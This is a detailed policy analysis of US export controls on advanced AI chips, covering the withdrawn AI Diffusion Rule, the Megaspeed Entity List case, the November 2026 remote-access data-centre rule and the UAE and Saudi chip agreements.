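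CSIS suggested that India was left out partly because of its history of nonalignment and Switzerland partly because of its neutrality, and that American officials saw some countries in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as likely smuggling routes. Malaysia shows both the appeal and the drawback of a national cap. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and the Chinese company ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that. But most of the planned capacity was for other customers, who would have faced the same limit.

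The Carnegie Endowment agreed with the structure of BIS's rule but not with its list of countries. It would have added Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU to the favoured group and given India a higher cap. It would also have dropped the 7 percent limit, which it thought added little security beyond the 25 percent limit and the other safeguards. Above all, it wanted middle-group governments to know that they could earn a place in the favoured group. The rule let them negotiate a larger total but described no way to move up.

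Companies objected to the burden. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*. BIS estimated that companies would have to make only about 800 additional submissions, a figure that leaves out most of the work behind each one. CSIS counted 19 requirements for universal status, on matters from chip transport to disposal. Large American cloud companies already met many of these, but a company from a middle-group country might have had to replace Chinese networking equipment throughout its buildings.

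Critics also feared that capped countries would look for other suppliers. CSIS did not expect Huawei to replace Nvidia soon, because Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind and China would need most of them itself. It thought middle-group countries were more likely to move away gradually, by cooperating on simpler chips and open models that were good enough for most purposes. But CSIS also expected switching costs to tie these countries more closely to American cloud companies. Both predictions could have come true, with countries depending on American clouds for the first few years and alternatives emerging once enough customers wanted them.

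### Withdrawal before the deadline

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". CSIS had thought the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and expand it. The department promised a formal repeal and a replacement later. It wrote on the web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

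The rule formally remained in place for the next 18 months, but officials did not enforce it. On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the decision to stop enforcement was itself a rule, because it applied to everyone and changed what companies had to do. Commerce therefore had to submit it to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to both houses and the head of GAO before they take effect, so that Congress has a chance to overturn them. Commerce had argued that its press release only began a longer process. GAO accepted this for the planned repeal, which was not yet final, but not for the decision to stop enforcement. Morrison Foerster reported that the formal removal in November 2026 also took ECCN 4E091 off the control list.

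Companies never had to obey the caps, so Spain and Portugal never became a test of steering. The episode doesn't show whether caps reduce smuggling, how many companies would accept inspections in return for more chips, or whether buyers would turn to Huawei. Orders from the four months before the deadline would not settle these questions either, because some buyers may have hurried to get chips before the caps applied, while others may have waited to see whether the new administration would drop them.

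The episode shows that ranking countries openly has political drawbacks, since allies protested before the caps had affected any sales. It also gave companies less reason to invest in compliance, because the schedule BIS published to give them three years of predictability lasted four months.

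## Telling high-risk customers from safe ones

The AI Diffusion Rule's caps would have limited the damage from approving the wrong buyer. Without them, more depends on judging each buyer correctly. US rules treat a customer as high-risk if BIS has put it on the Entity List, if a listed company owns it, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, or if it intends a prohibited use. A determined buyer can get around all of these tests.

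### Listing companies by name

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to add to the Entity List. A listing can cover far more than chips. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), they now need a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, and BIS will presume that applications should be denied.

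The list works best against companies with factories, products and a reputation, because they cannot easily start again under another name as a shell company can. Chung (2025) complains in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that BIS mostly punishes violations after the fact and relies on "static updates" to the list. BIS also keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it cannot confirm. Exporters must get signed statements from these companies about how they will use the goods, but a dishonest buyer will sign a false one.

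The US can also be slow to add new names to its trade blacklist. Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, cites a Reuters report that the Megaspeed listing was the first addition since October 2025. The 13-month gap began around the time Washington and Beijing agreed to a trade truce, but the timing alone does not show that the truce caused it.

### Owners and the affiliates rule

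Before September 2025, a listing did not extend to a company's subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named, as long as the subsidiary was not simply acting as its front. The affiliates rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register on 30 September 2025, closed this route by automatically restricting any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies.

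Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, gives an example. Listed companies A and B own 35 percent and 15 percent of company C. Together they hold 50 percent, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule covers D too, even though A and B's combined indirect stake in D is only 25 percent:

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

But a listed company could own 49 percent of a customer and choose its whole board without triggering the rule. The rule also did not cover a listed company's unlisted parent, because it extended restrictions only from owners to subsidiaries. BIS treated large minority stakes as red flags. An exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer had to find out the size of the stake or, if it could not, apply for a licence.

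The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension followed trade talks in which China paused new restrictions on rare earths and magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. BIS estimated that the suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications. At its estimate of about 30 minutes per form, that is about 120 hours of work, but tracing a customer's owners through several countries can take much longer than filling in the form.

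The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. China also extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

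The two governments had made the definition of a high-risk customer part of a trade negotiation. A subsidiary that needed a licence on 9 November 2025 might not have needed one the next day, even though nothing about its owners had changed.

### Headquarters and the May 2026 guidance

The ultimate-parent test covers Chinese groups whether or not BIS has listed them. It is blunt, because a Chinese supermarket chain needs a licence for advanced chips just as a military supplier does. It can also miss a company that Chinese backers finance or direct through a foreign owner.

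The test took effect in November 2023, but in 2026 officials disagreed about whether it had applied continuously since then. The AI Diffusion Rule had later moved some licence requirements to another part of the regulations, so when the Commerce Department gave up enforcing that rule, companies had to work out whether the older requirements still applied. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), some Chinese groups' subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia obtained advanced chips, assuming they needed no licence.

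On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced AI chips without restriction. Two days later, BIS published guidance that companies "must continue to obtain" licences for customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS said it had enforced this requirement since 2023. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that some officials privately thought the administration had left a gap. According to the report, they were arguing over whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to Chinese-linked firms.

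The November 2026 rule does not settle the argument. Morrison Foerster describes it as restoring earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which suggests that the AI Diffusion Rule had displaced requirements based on destination. The separate test based on a customer's parent company could still have applied. But even if BIS was right about the law, sellers who thought they needed no licence would not have applied for one, so BIS could have missed their sales. The confusion lasted from 13 May 2025 to 31 May 2026.

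### What the buyer plans to do

Rules based on how chips will be used address the danger most directly, but they depend heavily on what the buyer tells the seller. A buyer can use the same chips to recommend products one week and to help design weapons the next.

Intermediaries make customers harder to check. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS, 2026). The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, but a seller further up the chain might have seen only an order from a trading company.

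### Megaspeed

Megaspeed shows how much these tests can miss, even when the customer is very large. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and the *New York Times* that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, importing $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025.

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, the parent sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. It took the name Megaspeed in March 2023. That November a Singaporean shell company became its owner, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) identifies the new owner as Swiftdata, which had existed only since October.

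The ultimate-parent test took effect the same month. Megaspeed would have needed a licence for advanced chips under its original Chinese parent, but it did not need one under its Singaporean parent, because the United States did not enforce a general licence requirement for Singapore or Malaysia until November 2026. BIS therefore had no licence application to review before Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment, though the timing does not prove that anyone arranged the sale to avoid the test.

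Megaspeed's accounts raised further questions:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | $33 million | $3 billion |
| Revenue | 0 | $294 million |
| After-tax loss | $21,283 | $20 million |

Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Its imports from 2022 to 2025 were worth about 800 times as much. AsiaOne reports that the company's cash-flow statement showed less than $1 million going into investments in 2024. Suppliers, lenders or customers may therefore have financed most of the equipment, and a test of ownership would not identify them.

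It is unclear from the public record who ran Megaspeed. AsiaOne cites media reports that Alice Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023. But Tom's Hardware describes her as leading the company in 2024, when she committed it to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips. A joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026) also identifies her as chief executive at the time of a June 2025 inspection.

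The main question is who used Megaspeed's chips. Bloomberg found that the company imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked Megaspeed's data centres, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. It could have done so by shipping chips to China or by renting out their computing power from abroad. Shipping them without a licence would have broken US rules, whereas BIS itself described overseas rental as a loophole when it restricted the practice in November 2026.

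Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said that investigators "debunked" the claims of diversion. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that diversion had happened. The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues. Singapore is investigating possible breaches of its own laws, but says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

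The listing also shows what the affiliates rule would have changed. Megaspeed wholly owns Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company. If the rule had been in force, listing Megaspeed would have covered Speedmatrix automatically. With the rule suspended, BIS had to list Speedmatrix by name, and a new subsidiary could escape the restrictions until BIS found it. BIS would have had to name Swiftdata in either case, because the rule does not extend to a listed company's owners.

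A listing also does not bring back chips that a company already has, and the United States depends partly on other governments for help with those. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malaysia responded by advising its data-centre operators not to host or serve the seven companies.

### Why most refusals could be mistakes

When few applicants are high-risk, even an accurate screening process can refuse more safe buyers than high-risk ones. Suppose 1,000 companies apply and 20 are high-risk (all numbers here are invented). A moderate screen that catches 90 percent of high-risk applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of safe ones would refuse 18 high-risk companies and 49 safe ones. A strict screen that catches 95 percent but wrongly refuses 15 percent would refuse 19 high-risk companies and 147 safe ones.

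| | Moderate screen | Strict screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk buyers refused | 18 | 19 |
| High-risk buyers approved | 2 | 1 |
| Safe buyers refused | 49 | 147 |
| Safe buyers approved | 931 | 833 |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 73% | 89% |

The strict screen stops one more high-risk buyer but also refuses another 98 safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much computing power the high-risk buyer would get. Stopping a company that wants 200 chips may not justify turning away 98 safe customers, but stopping one that wants tens of thousands might.

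This is a good reason to screen large orders more carefully. If 100 of the applicants want large clusters and 2 percent of them are high-risk, applying the strict screen only to those 100 would add about 10 wrongful refusals instead of 98. But smugglers can split their orders to avoid the strict screen, as with the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption.

Officials could also investigate suspicious applicants further instead of refusing them immediately. That would spare some safe buyers from refusal, but it takes staff time. If each investigation took one official two weeks, investigating the moderate screen's 67 suspicious applicants would take almost three working years, and investigating the strict screen's 166 would take about seven.

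### Approving good customers in advance

Another approach is to have customers prove they are safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened such a scheme to data centres on 2 October 2024. It built on an older scheme for companies in India and China, and covered chips and the other equipment a data centre needs.

An approved operator had to meet security standards, keep records, report to BIS and accept reviews. It could move equipment within a country only to another of its own approved sites, and it needed separate permission to re-export anything to another company. The scheme excluded D:5 countries and certain military items. BIS lists approved companies in a supplement to its regulations.

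Vetting an operator once could save time for both the company and officials if the company plans many purchases, and it gives officials more to judge than a single order does. But a company will seek vetting only if the alternative is worse. The scheme covered destinations where advanced chips already needed a licence, so Megaspeed had no reason to seek approval for a data centre in Singapore. The licence requirements of November 2026 give companies there a stronger reason to seek it.

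A few months after BIS launched the scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule added universal and national versions of it. The Commerce Department soon declined to enforce those versions. A company deciding whether to spend money on extra security had to guess which conditions would last.

### The limits of BIS's capacity

Chung calls BIS "chronically understaffed and underfunded". He argues that it gets intelligence about foreign buyers through occasional emails, calls and briefings but needs a steady supply. He proposes that intelligence agencies lend BIS about ten specialists to work alongside its staff, which he thinks could make a real difference. They could trace shell companies before a sale instead of after. But BIS would need more secure offices and computer systems to keep such a team permanently.

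The Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them, and more staff would not remove that conflict. Chung thinks broader measures such as the 50 percent rule tend to stall more because of this conflict than because of opposition from BIS or the intelligence agencies. Better intelligence could ease the conflict by letting officials target fewer companies more accurately.

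For an honest buyer, the main burden of screening is the wait for an export licence, which typically takes two to three months. Investigating a suspected violator can take far longer. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later.

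Something other than staff shortages may explain that delay. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had allowed him to contact them. They declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to keep following normal procedure. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. In a joint statement, the two departments said only that Justice took the lead after the inspection. House Democrats have demanded the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

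## Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

If Megaspeed rented out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers, the licence rules did not clearly cover the arrangement. A customer who rents computing power sends data and instructions over a network and gets results back, while the chips stay in the data centre.

### Why renters needed no licence

Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. BIS similarly concluded that a foreigner who used software on an American server had not received an export, as long as they could not download it.

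BIS could still restrict rentals by attaching conditions to a licence. According to the Federal Register, its January 2026 rule on sales to China requires, as a licence condition, that the buyer screen its customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. But a Malaysian or Thai company with no Chinese parent needed no licence to buy chips for a data centre in its own country, so BIS had no licence to attach conditions to.

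The law was less clear when an operator bought chips specifically for a Chinese tenant. The ultimate-parent test covers chips "for" companies with headquarters in D:5 countries, and 3,000 chips that a Malaysian company reserves for a Chinese tenant are arguably for that tenant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated the test in its May guidance but did not require bona fide data-centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations to stop ongoing activity. In November BIS made several claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about the legal status of past deployments for Chinese customers. Operators who relied on the older opinions may therefore face questions about what they did before the new rule.

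### The dispute over BIS's authority

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS control remote access as well as exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill went to the Senate but had not become law when BIS acted in November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new rule under the 2018 Act as it stood. The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental service. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS also cited the Act to justify imposing the 132-page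 rule without first asking for public comments.

There is a good case that BIS has this power. It already restricts exports according to their use, for example in foreign supercomputers. A chip shipped to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is clearly an export, and the customers it will serve are part of how its owner will use it. The case against is that BIS is now indirectly restricting something it twice placed outside its regulations. The House vote also suggests that many members thought the law needed changing, but this is weak evidence because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position considerably without entirely overturning it.

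BIS's argument is strongest for chips that have not yet shipped and weakest for chips that have served the same Chinese tenant since 2024, because in the second case nobody is exporting or transferring anything. This may be why BIS threatens the operators of such data centres with "future export restrictions" if they do not get a licence. BIS can refuse an operator's next order even if the law does not let it act on chips already in place.

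Export rules also leave out data centres in the United States, because nothing is exported when a Chinese company rents chips in Texas. The rule's summary refers only to overseas data centres. The House bill could have covered those US rentals too.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS's staff will still have to interpret the rule and process the applications.

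### The licence for data centres

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the sender has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. In export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowledge, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. Data centres and exporters must also check whether anyone in those places owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

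The provision covers the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090 and other products that contain such chips, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. US rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if American content makes up only a small share of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, that exemption does not apply here.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. In H100s, that is:

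12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s without a licence, or about 200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. At roughly $25,000 per H100, the price CSIS used for its estimates, 757 of them would cost about $19 million, which is a small order for a large data centre.

The computing power of 758 H100s is also far too little to train the most advanced models. On the assumptions used earlier for the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, they would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But BIS is also concerned about Chinese companies running advanced models, for example to plan cyberattacks, and running a model takes much less computing power than training one.

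An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips between connected data centres. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that work as a single system, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok from the same operator. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the two are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence.

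The threshold also appears to count an operator's customers together. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing power provided to "companies" from D:5 countries, so ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would probably exceed it together. It does not appear to count unrelated operators together, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five operators, 3,500 in all, without any operator exceeding the threshold. Those chips would be hard to use for one large training run, but they could run finished models or train several smaller ones. Morrison Foerster says companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and the counting method in particular.

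An operator might buy chips for Malaysian customers and rent them to a Chinese company a year later. US rules treat a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator would need a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Without this provision, an operator could truthfully tell the seller that it had no Chinese customers, then sign one after delivery.

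**Existing services.** Data centre operators that were already providing significant computing power to these companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Licences usually take long enough that operators who do not apply almost immediately may not get an answer in time.

**Recommender systems.** Operators need no licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it will be hard to police. ByteDance, for example, uses recommender systems for its social media apps and also develops its own AI models. A data-centre operator would need to notice if a tenant switched chips from recommending videos to training a language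 model. The operator can easily count the tenant's chips but may not know what they are used for.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to Chinese companies that want to own the same chips abroad. BIS may think it is easier to end access to rented chips, since the operator can cut off a tenant who breaks the conditions.

### Five more countries

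The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS included all five because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries do not need this licence. In return, whoever ships the chips must send BIS reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exclusion applies only to the licence for these five countries, so an American cloud company still needs a licence for Kazakhstan, and for Johor if it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies there.

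Another provision concerns companies that design chips and pay a factory to make them. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre, unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut this presumption if the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for advanced chips. That should make it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips from a foreign factory through a designer in a third country, but it also makes it harder for genuine designers in places such as Singapore to get their chips made.

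Finally, the rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its worldwide licence requirement. It restores older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and keeps an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. The November rule names the countries that cause concern and leaves much of the world open, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule started from the whole world and exempted favoured countries. Portugal and Malaysia no longer face caps, but Malaysian companies must now apply for chips that American companies can bring into Malaysia freely.

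### Two data centres in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 5,000 H100s. It rents 3,000 of them to a Chinese AI company and the rest to Malaysian businesses. The Chinese tenant has about 47.5 million TPP, four times the threshold, and it does not use the chips for recommendations.

The operator needs a licence by 17 February. If BIS refuses, the operator can cut the tenant back to 757 chips and look for other customers for the remaining 2,243. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, those chips earn about $39 million a year, so a long search would be expensive. If a Malaysian bank and an Indonesian hospital group take the chips, the rule will have steered computing power from a high-risk user to partner countries, but if the chips stand idle, it will have blocked AI's spread.

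Now the operator orders 1,000 more H100s for the bank. It needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the Chinese tenant still has its 3,000 chips, the order also falls under the data-centre provision, even though that tenant will never use the new ones. BIS's wording covers chips for use in a data centre that serves such a tenant. One large Chinese customer can complicate every later purchase for the same site, which gives the operator a strong reason to move that customer to a separate building or drop it.

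An American cloud company has a data centre of the same size next door and also orders 1,000 H100s for a bank. The company needs no licence if it has no large Chinese tenant.

| Situation | Malaysian operator | American cloud company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New chips, no large Chinese tenant | Licence | No licence, but the exporter reports to BIS |
| New chips, large Chinese tenant at the site | Licence | Licence |
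| Existing chips, large Chinese tenant | Licence by 17 February 2027 | Licence by 17 February 2027 |

### Does the exclusion steer buyers or penalise partners?

The two companies face the same rules on Chinese tenants. The exclusion affects them differently only when neither has a Chinese tenant, which is when the Malaysian operator poses the least risk.

BIS has practical reasons to treat them differently. It can demand records from an American company and punish it directly, whereas it needed help from Singaporean police to inspect Megaspeed. Excluding American companies also gives its small staff fewer applications to read. But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to its honesty. Megaspeed showed how easily a business can acquire a new parent in a more convenient country, and a smuggler could look for an American parent. The reports might reveal this if BIS staff have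 time to study them.

For Malaysian operators, an ordinary wait for a licence matters less than not knowing whether they will get one. An American company can promise customers an opening date, which a Malaysian competitor can't do until it has a licence. Banks and hospitals that want computing power and don't mind who owns the chips will tend to choose the American company, and lenders may prefer it too.

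So the exclusion probably steers buyers to American clouds by putting local companies at a disadvantage. That serves the aim of spreading the American AI stack, at least in the short term. But it conflicts with keeping partner countries' goodwill, because a government that wants its own cloud industry will see the exclusion as protection for American firms.

BIS could reduce the disadvantage by approving trustworthy local operators as validated end users. A Malaysian company could then compete on similar terms after one thorough inspection. If BIS approves few operators or takes years to approve them, local companies may lease their buildings to American clouds instead of buying chips themselves.

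### Responses so far

Malaysia's government quickly promised to cooperate. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to inform all 117 approved projects, but first wanted the United States to clarify the licensing rules and how they applied to services for third parties. The government will also check whether companies have illegally sent chips out of the country, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

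Johari added that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. The American complaint about rentals would still apply even if none had, because a data centre can serve Chinese customers while its chips stay in Malaysia.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but not similar restrictions on investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The condition he described was that American companies could export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule's main provisions concern chips going into data centres, so he may have been referring to wider trade negotiations. His position could still conflict with the rule, because BIS has threatened countries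 that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

Singapore's government was reviewing the rule on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step towards keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands".

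Investors were less pleased. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company they treat as a data-centre stock, fell by as much as 19 percent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That was one company's low on a single day, so it shows alarm more than lasting damage.

Malaysia has a lot at stake. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35 percent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told him that money was still in Johor but had become "more selective". Projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers, or that have no clear way to comply, could struggle to get funding. Industry sources expected data centres with established customers and a wider range of services to suffer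 less.

A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project was more pessimistic, and thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be used. But he also said that operators often reserve more electricity than they are sure to need, to lock in the price, and set half of it aside for Chinese clients they hope to attract. Some of that capacity might therefore have gone unused anyway.

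The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that companies are also asking for help with the licences. They can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. BIS will then have about four weeks to make any changes before operators with large Chinese tenants must have their licences.

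## Chips in exchange for conditions: the Gulf agreements

BIS stopped requiring licences for G42, Microsoft's Emirati partner, four months before it began requiring them for Malaysian data centres. G42 and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, have made some of the largest deals so far for access to American chips. The United States approved sales to both on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. Their agreements are the best available test of whether the United States can check and enforce its conditions after delivery.

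### From waiting for licences to buying without them

Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment, but the licences still came slowly.

The big agreements came in May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The campus is centred on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American companies. Nvidia will supply its GB300 chips.

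Approvals for the chips followed on 19 November 2025. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* confirms that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. By the ratio CSIS used for the AI Diffusion Rule, that is:

35,000 × (50,000 ÷ 13,200) ≈ 133,000 H100s

The Diffusion Rule would have capped licensed sales to the whole UAE at 50,000 H100s over three years. Even a national validated end user, the most closely vetted kind of local company, could have had no more than 100,000 at the end of 2025.

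The approvals were small next to the companies' plans. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as it was approved to buy. Stargate UAE will also need far more than 35,000. Humain's latest project with Nvidia allots 84 megawatts to about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 109 megawatts, a ninth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity.

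On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted approved recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and Core42, its cloud company.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

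Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS expects the rule to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

BIS gave several reasons for the change, including the UAE's own export controls, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its help against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that BIS mentioned the UAE's role in the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. A country's help in a war is weak evidence of how well its companies guard chips, so the United States was acting partly to reward an ally.

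The July rule did not help Humain, but the company has kept expanding. By early September it was running AMD chips for customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced the 84-megawatt project with Nvidia. Humain plans to start installing the Nvidia chips in late 2026 and to add the next generation in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

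In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

### Four transactions under the July rule

Suppose G42 orders 50,000 GB300s in January 2027. Its supplier needs no licence, and the rule sets no limit on the number.

G42 then wants to pass 2,000 of them to a state-owned oil company. That transfer needs a licence, because the exemption applies only if the recipient and all end users are on the approved list.

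Next, G42 rents 300 GB300s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese group. The chips total about 18 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing. Being on the approved list does not exempt G42 from rules based on how a customer will use chips, so the November rule should still apply, and G42 would need a licence for further chips at that data centre.

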